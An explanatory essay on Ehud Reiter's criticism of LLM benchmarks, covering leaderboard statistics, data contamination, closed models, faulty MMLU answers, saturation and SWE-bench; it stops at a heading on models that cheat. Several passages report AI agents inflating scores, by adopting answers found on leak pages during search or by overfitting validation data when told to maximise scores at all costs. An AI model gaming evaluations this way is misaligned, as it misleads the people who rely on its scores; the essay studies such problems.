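# Ehud Reiter's critique of LLM benchmarks and data contamination

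## Ehud Reiter and his 2022 objection to leaderboards

Ehud Reiter is a computer scientist who specialises in natural language generation (NLG), the field of building systems that write text such as reports, summaries or explanations. Since 2022 he has argued on his blog that many published scores of large language models (LLMs) do not show what readers think they show. The University of Aberdeen's notice of his 2026 retirement, *Ehud Reiter*, lists two books on NLG, from 2000 and 2025, and Arria NLG, a company he co-founded whose software writes financial reports and weather forecasts. He took an early interest in evaluation, and in 2001 he and three colleagues reported a randomised controlled trial of an NLG system, a method from medicine that is still very rare in language research. On 1 and 2 June 2026 colleagues held a symposium in his honour, RetroEval, in Aberdeen. One of the organisers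 was Simone Balloccu, his former student, who led a survey of leaked test data. The preface to RetroEval's *Proceedings of the 1st Symposium on Natural Language Generation Evaluations* (2026) credits Reiter with alerting the field to the pitfalls of evaluation.

### Training data, test data and leaderboards

Suppose a programmer wants software that classifies film reviews by whether the reviewer liked the film. The programmer collects 10,000 reviews and has people mark each one as favourable or unfavourable. A learning program adjusts itself to fit 8,000 of them, the training data. It then labels the other 2,000, the test data, without access to the human marks. The percentage of its labels that match the human marks is the metric, in this case accuracy. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, and a leaderboard is a public ranking of programs by their scores on a benchmark.

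The reviews are split because a program that merely stored the 8,000 training reviews with their marks would score 100% on them but could only guess the mark of a new one. Its score on the training data therefore wouldn't measure how well it handles new reviews, which is what it is needed for. The test score has the same problem if the 2,000 test reviews get into the training data, which researchers call data contamination.

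A test can also be spoiled more subtly, without a leak. The programmer may build a hundred versions, score each on the same 2,000 reviews and keep the best. No version was trained on the test data, but the programmer used it to choose among them, so the winner may owe part of its score to quirks of those reviews. This is called overfitting to the test set. The textbook remedy is to set aside a third portion, the validation data, for choosing among versions, and to use the test data only once, at the end. Users of public benchmarks routinely break that rule, since thousands of them score their systems on the same items for years.

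Generated text is harder to score than a judgement of whether a review is favourable, because a task such as summarising a news story has many good answers. Researchers have therefore often scored generated text by its overlap with a human-written text. BLEU, long the standard metric in machine translation, and ROUGE, its counterpart in summarisation, both count shared runs of words.

### The post of November 2022

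Reiter regards structured quantitative tests of hypotheses as very important, but he objects to how leaderboards use measurement. In *NLG Evaluation*, his paper for the symposium, Reiter (2026) recalls that none of the 25 papers at the field's 1990 conference included such a test. In November 2022, before the debate about ChatGPT, he complained in *I dont like leaderboards* of "zillions of papers" that presented small improvements on leaderboard tasks, very few of them worth reading. By a leaderboard task he meant a dataset and a metric for which someone keeps a public record of the highest-scoring systems. He was responding to a call from the Association for Computational Linguistics for papers on whether reported gains on benchmarks mean anything. He argued that the science in leaderboard papers is often poor, that the data and metrics have little to do with real use, and that the competition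 draws people away from more important problems.

Reiter gave three scientific grounds for suspicion. Many experiments suffer from sloppy technique or buggy code, as he had learned from several projects that tried to reproduce published results. Many researchers also know the test data well, which may lead them to choose methods that suit it even if they never train on it. Finally, it is easy to run hundreds or thousands of experiments and report only the lucky one.

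Reiter's complaint about data and metrics would stand even if every experiment were flawless. A score can predict usefulness only if the test items resemble what users bring and the metric tracks what they value. In his own field, natural language generation (NLG), the most common datasets for news summarisation, CNN/DailyMail and XSum, do not in his view contain actual news summaries. A rule-based program wrote the weather forecasts in WeatherGov, a dataset used in many leaderboard papers, so researchers were training neural networks to imitate a simpler program that anyone with a practical need would just run. He was amazed that people still used ROUGE despite its well-documented flaws. BLEU correlates only weakly with usefulness, so the small differences in BLEU that decide leaderboard rankings may not matter to users. Most leaderboards for neural NLG avoided measuring factual accuracy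 properly, probably, he thought, because doing so is a lot of work. Almost all of them reported average performance, but people with safety at stake also need to know how bad the worst output can be.

Reiter's last objection is that leaderboards leave out user needs, maintenance and testing. A leaderboard fixes the task in advance, so competitors never have to find out what users want. It also fixes the data, so they never have to ask whether a system that works in 2022 will still work in 2025, even though maintenance makes up most of the lifetime cost of successful software. Neural systems also produce different outputs on different runs, which makes them very hard to test in the software engineer's sense, and leaderboard scores don't measure this problem. Reiter suspected that a fixation on leaderboards partly explained why these issues were neglected, but he had no evidence about the cause.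 There are other possible explanations. In 2026, Reiter himself pointed to the pressure to publish many papers and to reviewers who show limited interest in the quality of data and experiments.

### A thousand tries

A researcher acting in good faith can still publish a lucky result. Researchers usually compare a new system with the best existing one using a significance test, which gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two systems were equally good. By convention, the field accepts an improvement when that probability is below 5%. Suppose a researcher tries 1,000 variants, each with a different random seed or a slightly different setting, and all are exactly as good as the best existing system. Each has a 5% chance of passing a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the new system's favour, so about 50 will look like improvements. A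 two-sided test splits the 5% between "better" and "worse", so about 25 will look like improvements. The researcher needs only one for a paper, and readers of that paper have no way of knowing about the other 999 variants.

Reiter had already worked through smaller cases in *Testing Multiple Hypotheses* (2017). With 100 false hypotheses, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or 99.4%. A researcher who measures three qualities of one useless system and tries three statistical tests on each has nine chances of a false positive, and the chance of getting at least one is 1 − 0.95<sup>9</sup>, or 37%. The second figure is probably too high, because the formula treats the tests as independent and three tests on the same ratings will tend to agree, but the chance is still well above 5%.

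The standard fix is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of hypotheses. For 1,000 variants, the threshold becomes 0.00005, and the expected number of false alarms drops from 50 to 0.05. Another fix is to choose one variant on validation data and test only that one. Neither helps if a researcher keeps trying statistics and subgroups after the experiment until one gives a significant result, as one colleague told Reiter he had done. Medical researchers are required to register their hypotheses beforehand to prevent this.

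Reiter did not count how common the fault was in 2022. *Why Most Published Findings at SIGIR Are (Probably) False* (2025) provides a count for a neighbouring field, information retrieval, which studies search. It sampled 64 papers from the field's SIGIR conference. Of these, 63 compared some measure several times, 25 tested for significance, and only two of those 25 (8%) corrected for multiple hypotheses. This is one reader's count at one conference, but it fits what Reiter suspected.

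He made one exception, for shared tasks, in which an organiser sets a problem, withholds the test data until the entrants have submitted, and does the scoring. Entrants can still try 1,000 variants on their own validation data, but they have to commit themselves before the organiser scores anything, so a variant that got lucky in development has to do well again on items its makers have never seen. Familiarity with the test data can't guide the design either, and a bug in an entrant's own scoring code can't inflate the result. The 2025 position paper *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* takes this argument further, as its title suggests. Reiter's exemption covers only the charge of poor science, since a well-run shared task can still use forecasts that no forecaster wrote.

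### Hardt's defence of rankings

The best reply to Reiter's first charge comes from Moritz Hardt, who studies the science of benchmarks. Hardt once shared the worry. In Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015), he warned that competitors who adjust their models in response to test scores may keep climbing a leaderboard without improving true performance. A decade later, in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he listed the usual complaints about benchmarks, including overfitting and poor transfer to the real world, and conceded, "All of this is true." But he also argued that benchmarks had driven real progress. He said they could do so because the ranking of models tends to hold from one dataset to another, even though a model's accuracy on one is a poor guide to its accuracy on the next.

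The largest body of evidence comes from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions. Kaggle releases test items without their answers, scores every submission on one part of them for a public leaderboard, and keeps the scores on the other part secret until the end. If entrants were overfitting, their public scores would be clearly higher than their secret ones. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, including Hardt, compared the two scores across 120 competitions. The most popular of those scored by accuracy had drawn more than 35,000 submissions. The researchers found little sign of overfitting. Even among the top 10% of submissions, the effect was typically below one percentage point, and the five competitions with large gaps had very small test sets or a faulty split between the two parts.

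Kaggle is a weak test of Reiter's charge, however, because entrants never see the answers and someone else does the scoring, much as in the shared tasks he exempted. ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers reused for nearly a decade, is closer to what he had in mind. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues built new test sets and ran existing models on them. On one of these, the leading model's accuracy (counting an answer as right if the true label was among its five best guesses) fell from 96.2% to 95.6%, and none of the original top thirteen moved by more than one place. Hardt also cites ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images designed to differ from ImageNet in everything except size. When researchers retrained the main ImageNet models on it from scratch, they ranked in the same order.

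Heavy reuse of test sets does so little damage partly because the sets are large. If 1,000 systems all have a true accuracy of 80% and chance affects each score independently, the luckiest will score about 84% on a test set of 1,000 items, but only about 81.3% on one of 10,000, the minimum size that Roelofs and colleagues suggest. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) explains that the problem is harder when researchers see each score before they design the next system, since they can then fit their systems to the quirks of the test set. The paper treats this as the real source of suspicion about famous benchmarks.

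*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) studied that case with AI agents in place of researchers. One agent improved a model over many rounds, guided by its validation scores. Another compressed the winning strategy into a note of at most 32 or 64 tokens (words or pieces of words). A fresh agent then tried to rebuild the model from the note and the training data alone. Across eight datasets, 32 tokens were enough to recover most of the performance. A note that short can hold a general recipe but hardly any of the peculiarities of particular test items, which suggests that the gains were real. When the experimenters instead gave the agents access to the validation data itself and told them to maximise the score at all costs, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on unseen data at 38 of 102 checkpoints. That advantage disappeared when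 a fresh agent worked from the note.

This evidence makes one of Reiter's three grounds for suspicion, the number of tries, look less dangerous than he feared, at least on large test sets. It makes familiarity with the test data look more dangerous, which supports his exemption for shared tasks. It does not change the concern about bugs.

Stable rankings do not justify the typical leaderboard paper either. In the ImageNet results just described, nine of the top thirteen models changed position, each by a single place. Such changes hardly matter to someone who wants to know which families of models are good, but they matter a great deal to an author whose whole claim is to have moved from second place to first. Roelofs and colleagues chose not to study rank changes for a related reason, which is that chance alone will reorder entrants when many of them have nearly equal scores. Reiter's complaint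 was about small improvements, and Hardt's evidence does very little to counter it.

The defence is also weaker for LLMs, as Hardt says himself. The ImageNet models had all trained on the same data, whereas LLMs train on huge collections of web text that outsiders cannot inspect, and some have had far more practice than others at the kind of task in the test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, argue that such practice distorts comparisons, although it is not malpractice, as training on the test items themselves would be. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, report that current benchmarks give contradictory rankings of LLMs, even when they aim to test similar skills. They propose giving every model the same additional training for the benchmark before testing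 it. Across 61 models and 24 benchmarks, this made the rankings agree much more closely. However, the method measures what a model could achieve after such training, and most people use a model as it comes. Zhang and colleagues accept that direct testing is still useful for judging how well a model performs without that training.

Hardt's work concerns whether a ranking on one set of items will hold on another, so it doesn't answer Reiter's other two charges, that leaderboards rank things users don't care about and that they draw attention away from requirements, maintenance and testing. A ranking on WeatherGov might replicate perfectly on new WeatherGov texts, but it would still measure how well neural networks imitate a rule-based program.

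## How test data leaks into models, and what Balloccu's survey counted

The programmer with 10,000 film reviews could protect the test data by setting 2,000 of them aside. Companies that build LLMs can't do this as easily, because they train on a large part of the web, where researchers have put most benchmarks. In *I'm very worried about data contamination* (March 2024), Reiter described three ways test items can reach a model: web pages in its training data, prompts that users type, and live web search during the test. He suspected that the damage could be huge, though he had no good data on its size.

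### Test data on the web

Reiter's example of a leak through web pages comes from news summarisation. In the CNN/DailyMail dataset, the summary of a news story is the highlights published with it. In XSum, the first sentence of a BBC article serves as the summary of the rest. The articles are on the web with their highlights and first sentences, and so are the datasets. A model could therefore get a perfect score by reproducing its training data, and that score would not measure how well it summarises new articles.

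Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2024), in *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task*, compiled a public database of reported cases of overlap between test and training data. Contributors reported that XSum appears in four large text collections that developers use for training, and that it contaminated GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2. The database counts any overlap, however small, so an entry may represent only a few items.

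Overlap between training data and test questions doesn't always raise scores. For its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI searched GPT-4's training data for the exam questions used to test the model, then compared the model's scores on the questions found there with its scores on the rest. The differences were mostly small and went in both directions. On one US history exam, four of the five free-response questions were in the training data, and GPT-4 did slightly worse on those four than on the fifth. OpenAI concluded that contamination had not substantially affected the overall results.

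### Near-duplicates

OpenAI's check looked for matching 50-character strings, so it would miss a reworded test question. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) uses "soft contamination" to mean training on items that match a test item in content but not in wording. In one example, a programming exercise asks for a function to flatten a nested list, and the training data contained different code that did the same job.

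They searched the training data of Olmo 3, whose developers publish it. The search covered a 1% sample of the text from the main training stage and everything from the later stages. They found at least one near-duplicate for every test problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the programming contest problems in CodeForces. OpenAI's string matching would have removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.3% of the MBPP ones. All the standard filters together would have removed 11% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP ones.

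The 76% figure needs some care because repeated checks make a false match more likely. An LLM judged whether each candidate was a duplicate, and in a hand-checked sample it wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of the non-duplicates. At that rate, 100 checks on a problem with no duplicates would almost certainly produce at least one false match. The researchers had a stronger model re-check the accepted pairs, which should have removed many of the errors, and they note that the first judge also missed real duplicates. The MBPP result is more reliable, since about 40% of the closest matches there were duplicates.

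To measure the effect on scores, they split the 250 items of MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, into two halves. They trained three models on 10,000 ordinary examples, then trained fresh copies on the same set with 500 examples replaced by rewritten items from the first half, four versions of each. That rate, four in 10,000, is their estimate of how often Olmo's data duplicates any given MBPP problem. After ten passes through the data, the copies trained on duplicates scored 10 to 11 points higher on the second half of MuSR than the models trained only on ordinary examples, although no duplicates came from that half.

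The effect varied a good deal. Part of Olmo's gap arose because the clean copy got worse during training. In a separate logic-puzzle experiment, rewritten duplicates barely helped, and one kind of rewriting lowered the score. Duplicates of MBPP problems also raised the score on HumanEval, another programming benchmark, from 55% to 67%, which looks like ordinary learning.

Still, the MuSR result makes contamination harder to define. A model can score higher on test items that never leaked because it was trained on items very similar to others in the same test. This closely resembles what Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt call training on the test task. Someone who wants a model to solve short Python exercises has no reason to mind, but someone who reads the score as a measure of general reasoning will overrate the model. Spiesberger and colleagues also acknowledge that if developers train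 on every common task, the models may be useful even if their generalisation is largely shallow.

### Test data in prompts

Test questions typed into a chatbot leak into a model only if the company keeps the conversation and later trains on it. Reiter describes a researcher who reveals a human-written reference text by asking an LLM to grade a generated text against it. He also points out that if one researcher pastes a test set into a chatbot, another who has carefully guarded the same test set will still get a contaminated result.

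In *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (2024), Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues call this indirect data leaking and tried to measure it for ChatGPT's first year. Simone Balloccu had earned a doctorate at Aberdeen and was working at Charles University in Prague with the three co-authors. Balloccu moved to TU Darmstadt in October 2024 to lead a research group on language processing for expert fields, according to the university's *New at the Department* (2024).

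The team argued that a company would struggle to filter out such leaks, because researchers add instructions to test items and sometimes alter the items. The instructions may also make the items more useful for training than the same text on a web page, since they describe the task the model should perform.

Balloccu and colleagues searched five scholarly databases and the proceedings of major conferences for work on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, from late November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, to early October 2023. They included preprints, since a leak happens whether or not anyone publishes the paper, and work from other fields such as medicine and psychology. The search found 255 papers. They dropped 43 that contained no evaluation or were opinion pieces with only minimal tests. Of the remaining 212, 70 had passed peer review.

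Balloccu's team used OpenAI's data policy to decide what counted as a leak. Under that policy, OpenAI could train on content from its services for individuals, such as the ChatGPT website, but not on content sent through the API, the interface for programmers. The team therefore counted a paper as leaking data if its authors had used the website. Users could opt out of training, but the team found no evidence that any of these authors had done so.

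By this rule, 90 of the 212 papers leaked data, or 42%. Reiter's post gives the total as 216 instead of the paper's 212, but the rounded percentage is the same. The better-known number, 255, is the count before screening, and 90 is 35% of that.

The 90 papers exposed about 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets. About 94% of the samples came from datasets that the team treated as a whole, often because a paper did not name the portion it had used, and a whole dataset normally includes training items. Test and validation sets made up 5.6%, or roughly 264,000 samples. Where a paper did not mention sampling, the team assumed that it had used all the data, which may overstate the total. But the count also leaves out unpublished experiments and data sent through the API before March 2023, which OpenAI's policy then allowed it to use for training.

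More than half of the datasets had leaked almost completely. Some researchers put the correct answers in their prompts, which the team considered the worst kind of leak. Most of the papers that leaked data date from before OpenAI opened ChatGPT's API on 1 March 2023, but some researchers were still using the website in September, often because it was free.

The survey also looked at how well the papers had evaluated ChatGPT. Of the 212 papers, 101 did not compare it with any open model or older method. Another 88 compared them unequally, typically by scoring ChatGPT on a small random sample and the other systems on the whole benchmark. That leaves 23 papers with a fair comparison. Many samples had only 10 to 50 items, and with ten items a difference has to exceed 30 percentage points to be statistically significant. Peer review made little difference to these problems. Reproducibility was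 mixed, with 91% of the papers giving their prompts but only 53% providing a working repository of code or data, and only 62 papers (29%) reporting which version of the model they had used.

### From exposure to distorted scores

Balloccu's survey measured how often data leaks, which Reiter noted differs from how often experiments are compromised. A leak could distort a result only if OpenAI trained on the conversation, the training raised the score, and someone then tested the updated model on the same items. The 90 papers' own scores may therefore be sound, and any harm would fall on later papers that used the same datasets. Balloccu and colleagues left the effect on scores to future work.

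A model may know something about a test without knowing the answers. Nikolay Babakov, whose doctorate Reiter co-supervised, and Alberto Bugarín-Diz showed this in a paper for RetroEval. They were testing whether LLMs can draw causal graphs, diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. Their benchmark uses 35 published graphs, so they first checked what the models already knew. They gave each model the source paper's name, and its web address if it had one, and asked for the graph's variables. If the model listed them correctly, they asked for the arrows.

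GPT-5.4 correctly listed the variables of five graphs but rebuilt only two of the graphs without error. On the other three, it made between 0.2 and 0.73 errors per variable. Babakov and Bugarín-Diz kept those three in their experiment and removed the two that GPT-5.4 had rebuilt without error.

The check can err in both directions. One of the two graphs with a perfect score has only five variables: pollution and smoking as causes of lung cancer, and an X-ray result and breathlessness as its effects. A model could work out those arrows without having seen the graph. GPT-5.4 also did much better on the three graphs it had partly recognised than its average of 1.71 errors per variable on the graphs that stayed in the experiment. It may have remembered some of their arrows, or those graphs may be easier. Balloccu and colleagues add that tests of recall detect only extreme memorisation, and that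 some companies filter out text that closely matches their training data.

### Answers found during the test

Researchers could once guard against contamination by writing new test items after a model's training had ended. But a model that searches the web can find those items if they are online. Reiter concluded in *Do LLMs cheat on benchmarks* (December 2025) that test data for such models must be kept off the internet entirely. He cited a finding that some models' performance on question-answering benchmarks fell by 15% when they lost access to Hugging Face, a website where researchers share datasets.

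That finding is narrower than his summary suggests. In *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025), Han, Mankikar and colleagues tested three of Perplexity's search agents on three benchmarks. For about 3% of the questions, the agents came across a copy of the benchmark on Hugging Face. The drop of about 15% applies only to those questions, so it comes to roughly half a percentage point across a whole benchmark, which matters only when leading systems have very close scores. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page.

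Later copies and discussions on sites other than Hugging Face also seem to have raised scores. When Han and colleagues limited the search to pages from before each benchmark's release, scores on two of the three benchmarks fell. This evidence is weaker because the date filter was imperfect.

In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for leaks across the whole web, using medical questions. Many of these questions come from real exams, and revision sites reproduce them with answers. An agent called Tongyi DeepResearch found a page that gave the answer for nearly a quarter of the questions from one Indian exam set. It usually adopted the answers it found. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, its provisional answer was right 8% of the time just before it found such a page and 90% of the time just after, though the 8% figure treats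 cases where it had no answer yet as wrong.

The effect on total scores was much smaller. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both question and answer for 60 of 100 licensing-exam questions. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without. Wang and colleagues put the largest inflation at 4%, on 149 questions from the very difficult benchmark Humanity's Last Exam. Even that looks high, because they detected leaked answers for only three of the 149 questions, which could add at most two percentage points.

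Memorized answers can also distort tests of search. BrowseComp is meant to measure how well agents find obscure facts online, but The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* reports that models answered up to 44.5% of its questions with search switched off. On *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), which uses questions too recent for the models to have learned the answers, they answered less than 2% without search. With search switched on, the models scored 25 to 40 points lower on LiveBrowseComp than on BrowseComp.

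### Closed models

Most of the models in these studies are closed, so outsiders can use them only through the owner's service and can't inspect the training data. OpenAI reports that contamination made little difference to GPT-4's exam scores, but nobody else can repeat the check.

Closed models also make experiments hard to replicate. In July 2024 Reiter noted in *Challenges in Evaluating LLMs* that an experiment with GPT-4 in January might give different results in July because OpenAI had changed the model. He had also recently reviewed a paper that used text-davinci-003, a once-popular version of GPT-3, but he could no longer find the model, so even the paper's authors could not have repeated their experiment. Reiter suggested using open models with fixed, downloadable versions, but expected reviewers to complain that these were not the best models available.

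Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) generalize this point in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* In addition to changing versions, they raise two problems with closed products. A closed product may combine a language model with hidden instructions, filters and web search, so a researcher can't tell which part produced the score. It also returns little besides text, but many tests need the probabilities the model assigns to different continuations. They conclude that closed models are generally unsuitable for evaluating a model, comparing models or explaining how they work, and that reviewers may reject a paper that uses one without good justification.

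They allow some exceptions. One success is enough to show that a system can do a task, whatever happens to the system afterwards. A closed model can also produce a solution that people can check independently, such as a mathematical proof. And researchers who study how AI affects people should generally study the products people use, which are often closed. This last exception is a large one, because a hospital choosing between two closed products needs to know how well they work and can't learn that from a study of an open model.

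Outsiders can keep testing the same version of a model if they can download its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. To check for contamination, they also need the training data, which only a few developers release. Olmo's developers do, and Spiesberger and colleagues found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test set in it, even though the developers had filtered the data. The developers had also reported scores on that benchmark. They have since fixed the error. Spiesberger and colleagues warn against concluding that Olmo is unusually contaminated, since they could find the copies only because its developers had published the data.

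## Benchmarks that are faulty, too easy or unlike real use

In four posts between December 2024 and March 2025, Reiter complained of problems that keeping test data secret would not fix: well-known benchmarks contain wrong answers, have become too easy or test things that few users need. Until then he had paid little attention to LLM benchmarks and had assumed that the scores companies quote when announcing a model were meaningful.

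### Wrong answers in MMLU

MMLU is a popular benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from law to virology. In *We need better LLM benchmarks* (January 2025), Reiter called it "quite buggy" because it can score correct answers as wrong. His evidence came from *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024), for which 14 experts checked 100 questions in each subject. They found faults in 57% of the virology questions, and the paper estimates that 6.49% of the whole benchmark is faulty.

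A perfect model would lose marks wherever the answer key is wrong. If it lost the marks for all 6.49% of questions that are faulty, it would score about 93.5%. The real ceiling is probably a little higher, because a perfect model might still pick the key's answer when a question is unclear or has two right answers. Reiter noticed that many models scored close to 90% and suggested that this might already be the maximum. By this estimate, they still had at least three points to gain.

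A score far above the ceiling would be a bad sign, because the model may have memorised the answer key. To score 98%, even a model that got every sound question right would have to match the key on more than two-thirds of the faulty ones. Gema and colleagues found that in professional law and formal logic, some models did at least as well on faulty questions as on sound ones, possibly because they had memorised the key.

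Faulty questions can also change rankings. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B came 16th on the full virology set and joint first on the sound questions. But only 43 of the 100 checked virology questions were sound, so the models in joint first place got just one more question right than those in joint fifth.

### Saturation

Reiter also listed MMLU, GSM8K (school-level math word problems) and MATH (competition problems) as too easy. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when leading models all score so close to its practical maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them.

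In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measured saturation in 60 benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and a 500-problem version of MATH. For each benchmark, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores by the standard error, the typical size of a difference due to chance. Their saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is the result of that division. The index is 1 when the two scores are equal and falls towards 0 as the gap grows relative to the standard error. They call saturation high when the index is 0.7 or above, as it was for 29 of the 60 benchmarks.

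That count depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues adjust for test size. To stop huge test sets from dominating the results, they treat a benchmark of n items as if it had only √n. Suppose the best and fifth-best models score 92% and 90% on a benchmark of 10,000 items. Treated as 100 items, the benchmark has a standard error of about four points and an index of 0.78, so it counts as highly saturated. With all 10,000 items, the standard error is 0.4 points and the index is almost zero. When the researchers used the full number of items, the order of the benchmarks hardly changed, but only 18% of them stayed in the same saturation category out of five. Their comparisons between benchmarks are therefore more reliable than the claim that nearly half are saturated.

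Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated than newer ones, though chance could explain the difference. Benchmarks with secret test data were no less saturated than public ones, but the sample included only four secret benchmarks. Secrecy prevents leaks, but a benchmark can also saturate because models have become good at the task. Akhtar and colleagues point out that this is welcome if the test is valid. Even then, a saturated benchmark can't help a buyer choose between the leading models.

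### Susan's choice

A buyer also needs benchmarks that test the right task. In *Do LLM benchmarks ignore NLG?* (December 2024), Reiter examined Amazon's evaluation of its Nova models, which used dozens of benchmarks. Most of the text benchmarks asked the model to pick an option or give a short answer. Very few assessed whether it could write a good text, although writing is what the public thinks LLMs are for. One checked only simple constraints, such as whether a text had at least 25 sentences. Amazon evaluated summaries with ROUGE, which Reiter had criticised in 2022. The only measure of generated text he trusted was COMET, a translation metric. He chose Nova as a good recent example and thought Amazon's testing was better than much of what he saw elsewhere. Stanford University's HELM Lite suite had seven benchmarks for answering knowledge questions, two for mathematics and one for translation,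 which it scored with BLEU.

Reiter imagines Susan, who has to choose an LLM for a system that summarises doctor-patient consultations. She looks for a benchmark on that task, but Reiter knows of none. She then looks at general summarisation, where the most common results are ROUGE scores on CNN/DailyMail and XSum, the news datasets whose "summaries" he had already rejected. Finally, she could pick the model that does best at answering questions and solving mathematical problems, and assume that it will also summarise consultations well. Reiter calls this "a very dangerous assumption". It may be right, but she has no benchmark score with which to check it. Zhang and colleagues also found that benchmarks rank LLMs inconsistently even when they aim at similar skills, which gives her little reason for confidence.

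Susan's problem concerns construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it claims to measure. *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, by Bean, Hafner and colleagues, compares the problem to LinkedIn puzzle games that tell players they are smarter than 95% of chief executives. The players may well be faster at the puzzle, but puzzle speed is a poor measure of intelligence.

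A larger review by the same group, *Measuring what Matters* (2025), suggests that Reiter's examples are typical. Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts examine 445 benchmarks from six leading conferences. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and about 41% used at least some artificial ones. Only 16% used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare results. About 53% came with some evidence that they measured what they were meant to measure.

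Many of the benchmarks also used material that was easy to get, which can distort a test in ways that are hard to see. Bean and colleagues cite questions from a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The examiners chose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a good score does not predict how well a model will handle larger numbers.

The percentages are approximate, because two experts who coded the same 46 papers agreed only moderately. The review also gives obscure benchmarks as much weight as famous ones, so it is a better guide to how researchers build benchmarks than to the benchmarks companies quote.

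Reiter feared that poor benchmark coverage would also steer what companies build. In *Benchmarks distract us from what matters* (March 2025), he described a conversation with a journalist, who speculated that people dismissed the improved emotional sensitivity of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 because no standard benchmark measured it. Reiter valued that improvement because he works on systems that support patients and had repeatedly seen LLMs produce upsetting texts. He had tried and failed to get support for benchmarks of this ability. He thought that a lack of benchmarks makes an ability seem unimportant, which reduces interest in building benchmarks for it. This was one conversation, and the journalist may have been exaggerating to provoke him.

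### Coding, the best case for benchmarks

Some readers told Reiter that coding benchmarks might be an exception, since many developers use LLMs at work. He responded in *Do LLM coding benchmarks measure real-world utility?* (January 2025) by examining SWE-bench, the best coding benchmark he knew. Its items are real bug reports and feature requests from complex open-source projects such as the web framework Django. The model has to change the project's code, and it succeeds if the new code passes the associated tests, which check whether the code behaves as expected.

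A pass shows that the code works in the cases the tests cover, but not whether it is secure, fast or easy for others to understand and maintain. The score also doesn't measure how long a developer would need to repair a failed attempt, or how well the model works with people.

Reiter contrasted SWE-bench with a study at the technology company Cisco. In *Transforming Software Development*, Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2024) asked 26 engineers to use GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, in their everyday work. The engineers kept detailed logs, and the researchers compared the engineers' times with those for similar tasks done without Copilot. Coding time fell by about 35% on average, with reductions of up to 60% on repetitive tasks but only about 26% on complex ones. Copilot did best with JavaScript and worst with C and C++. Some of its code worked but was too slow to use. In one case it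 called a slow function three times instead of calling it once and storing the result.

A manager can see from this where the tool helps, which a single SWE-bench score can't show. However, the study is a weak measurement of the saving. Tasks were not randomly assigned to the two conditions, and as the engineers learned what Copilot was good at, they used it mainly for that. Reiter suspected that they also worked faster because they knew they were in a study. Coding agents can now make a change across several files from one prompt, which Copilot could not do in 2024.

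Reiter had no data on whether a good SWE-bench score predicts real usefulness. A study published in March 2026 provided some, using SWE-bench Verified, a version of the benchmark that OpenAI had checked and released in August 2024. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 AI-written solutions for three of the benchmark's projects without knowing who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written solutions that the projects had accepted, and approved only 68% of those. Even after an adjustment for this strictness, they would have turned down about half of the AI solutions that passed the benchmark's tests. Some of the rejected solutions were badly written, while others broke other code or failed to fix the problem.

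This supports Reiter's point about maintainability and shows that the tests miss some plain errors. It probably understates what the agents could do, since they had one attempt each, whereas a human developer would get comments and revise. The newest model tested dates from September 2025.

By then, SWE-bench Verified had lost its main sponsor. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (February 2026) cites training leakage and flawed tests. According to Epoch AI's September 2026 page on the benchmark, models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Leakage raises scores and flawed tests lower them, so adding or subtracting a few points can't correct for both. The maintainers found a wrongly rejected solution for only one of 27 problems, but OpenAI had found the faulty tests among problems that models often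 failed, where such tests are likely to be more common.

OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro. Less than five months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026), Jatin Ganhotra concludes that no leaderboard deserves trust without an audit trail, including checks for leaks and a second score on any cleaner subset of the items. Ganhotra had earlier pointed out to Reiter that a model's overall SWE-bench score may not predict how well it does on a particular type of problem.

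In October 2026 the coding company Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0, which grades AI-written changes on whether a project's maintainer would accept them into the project. This largely addresses Reiter's complaint that SWE-bench ignores maintainability. It doesn't measure how much time a developer saves, which was the question in the Copilot study.

### Models that cheat

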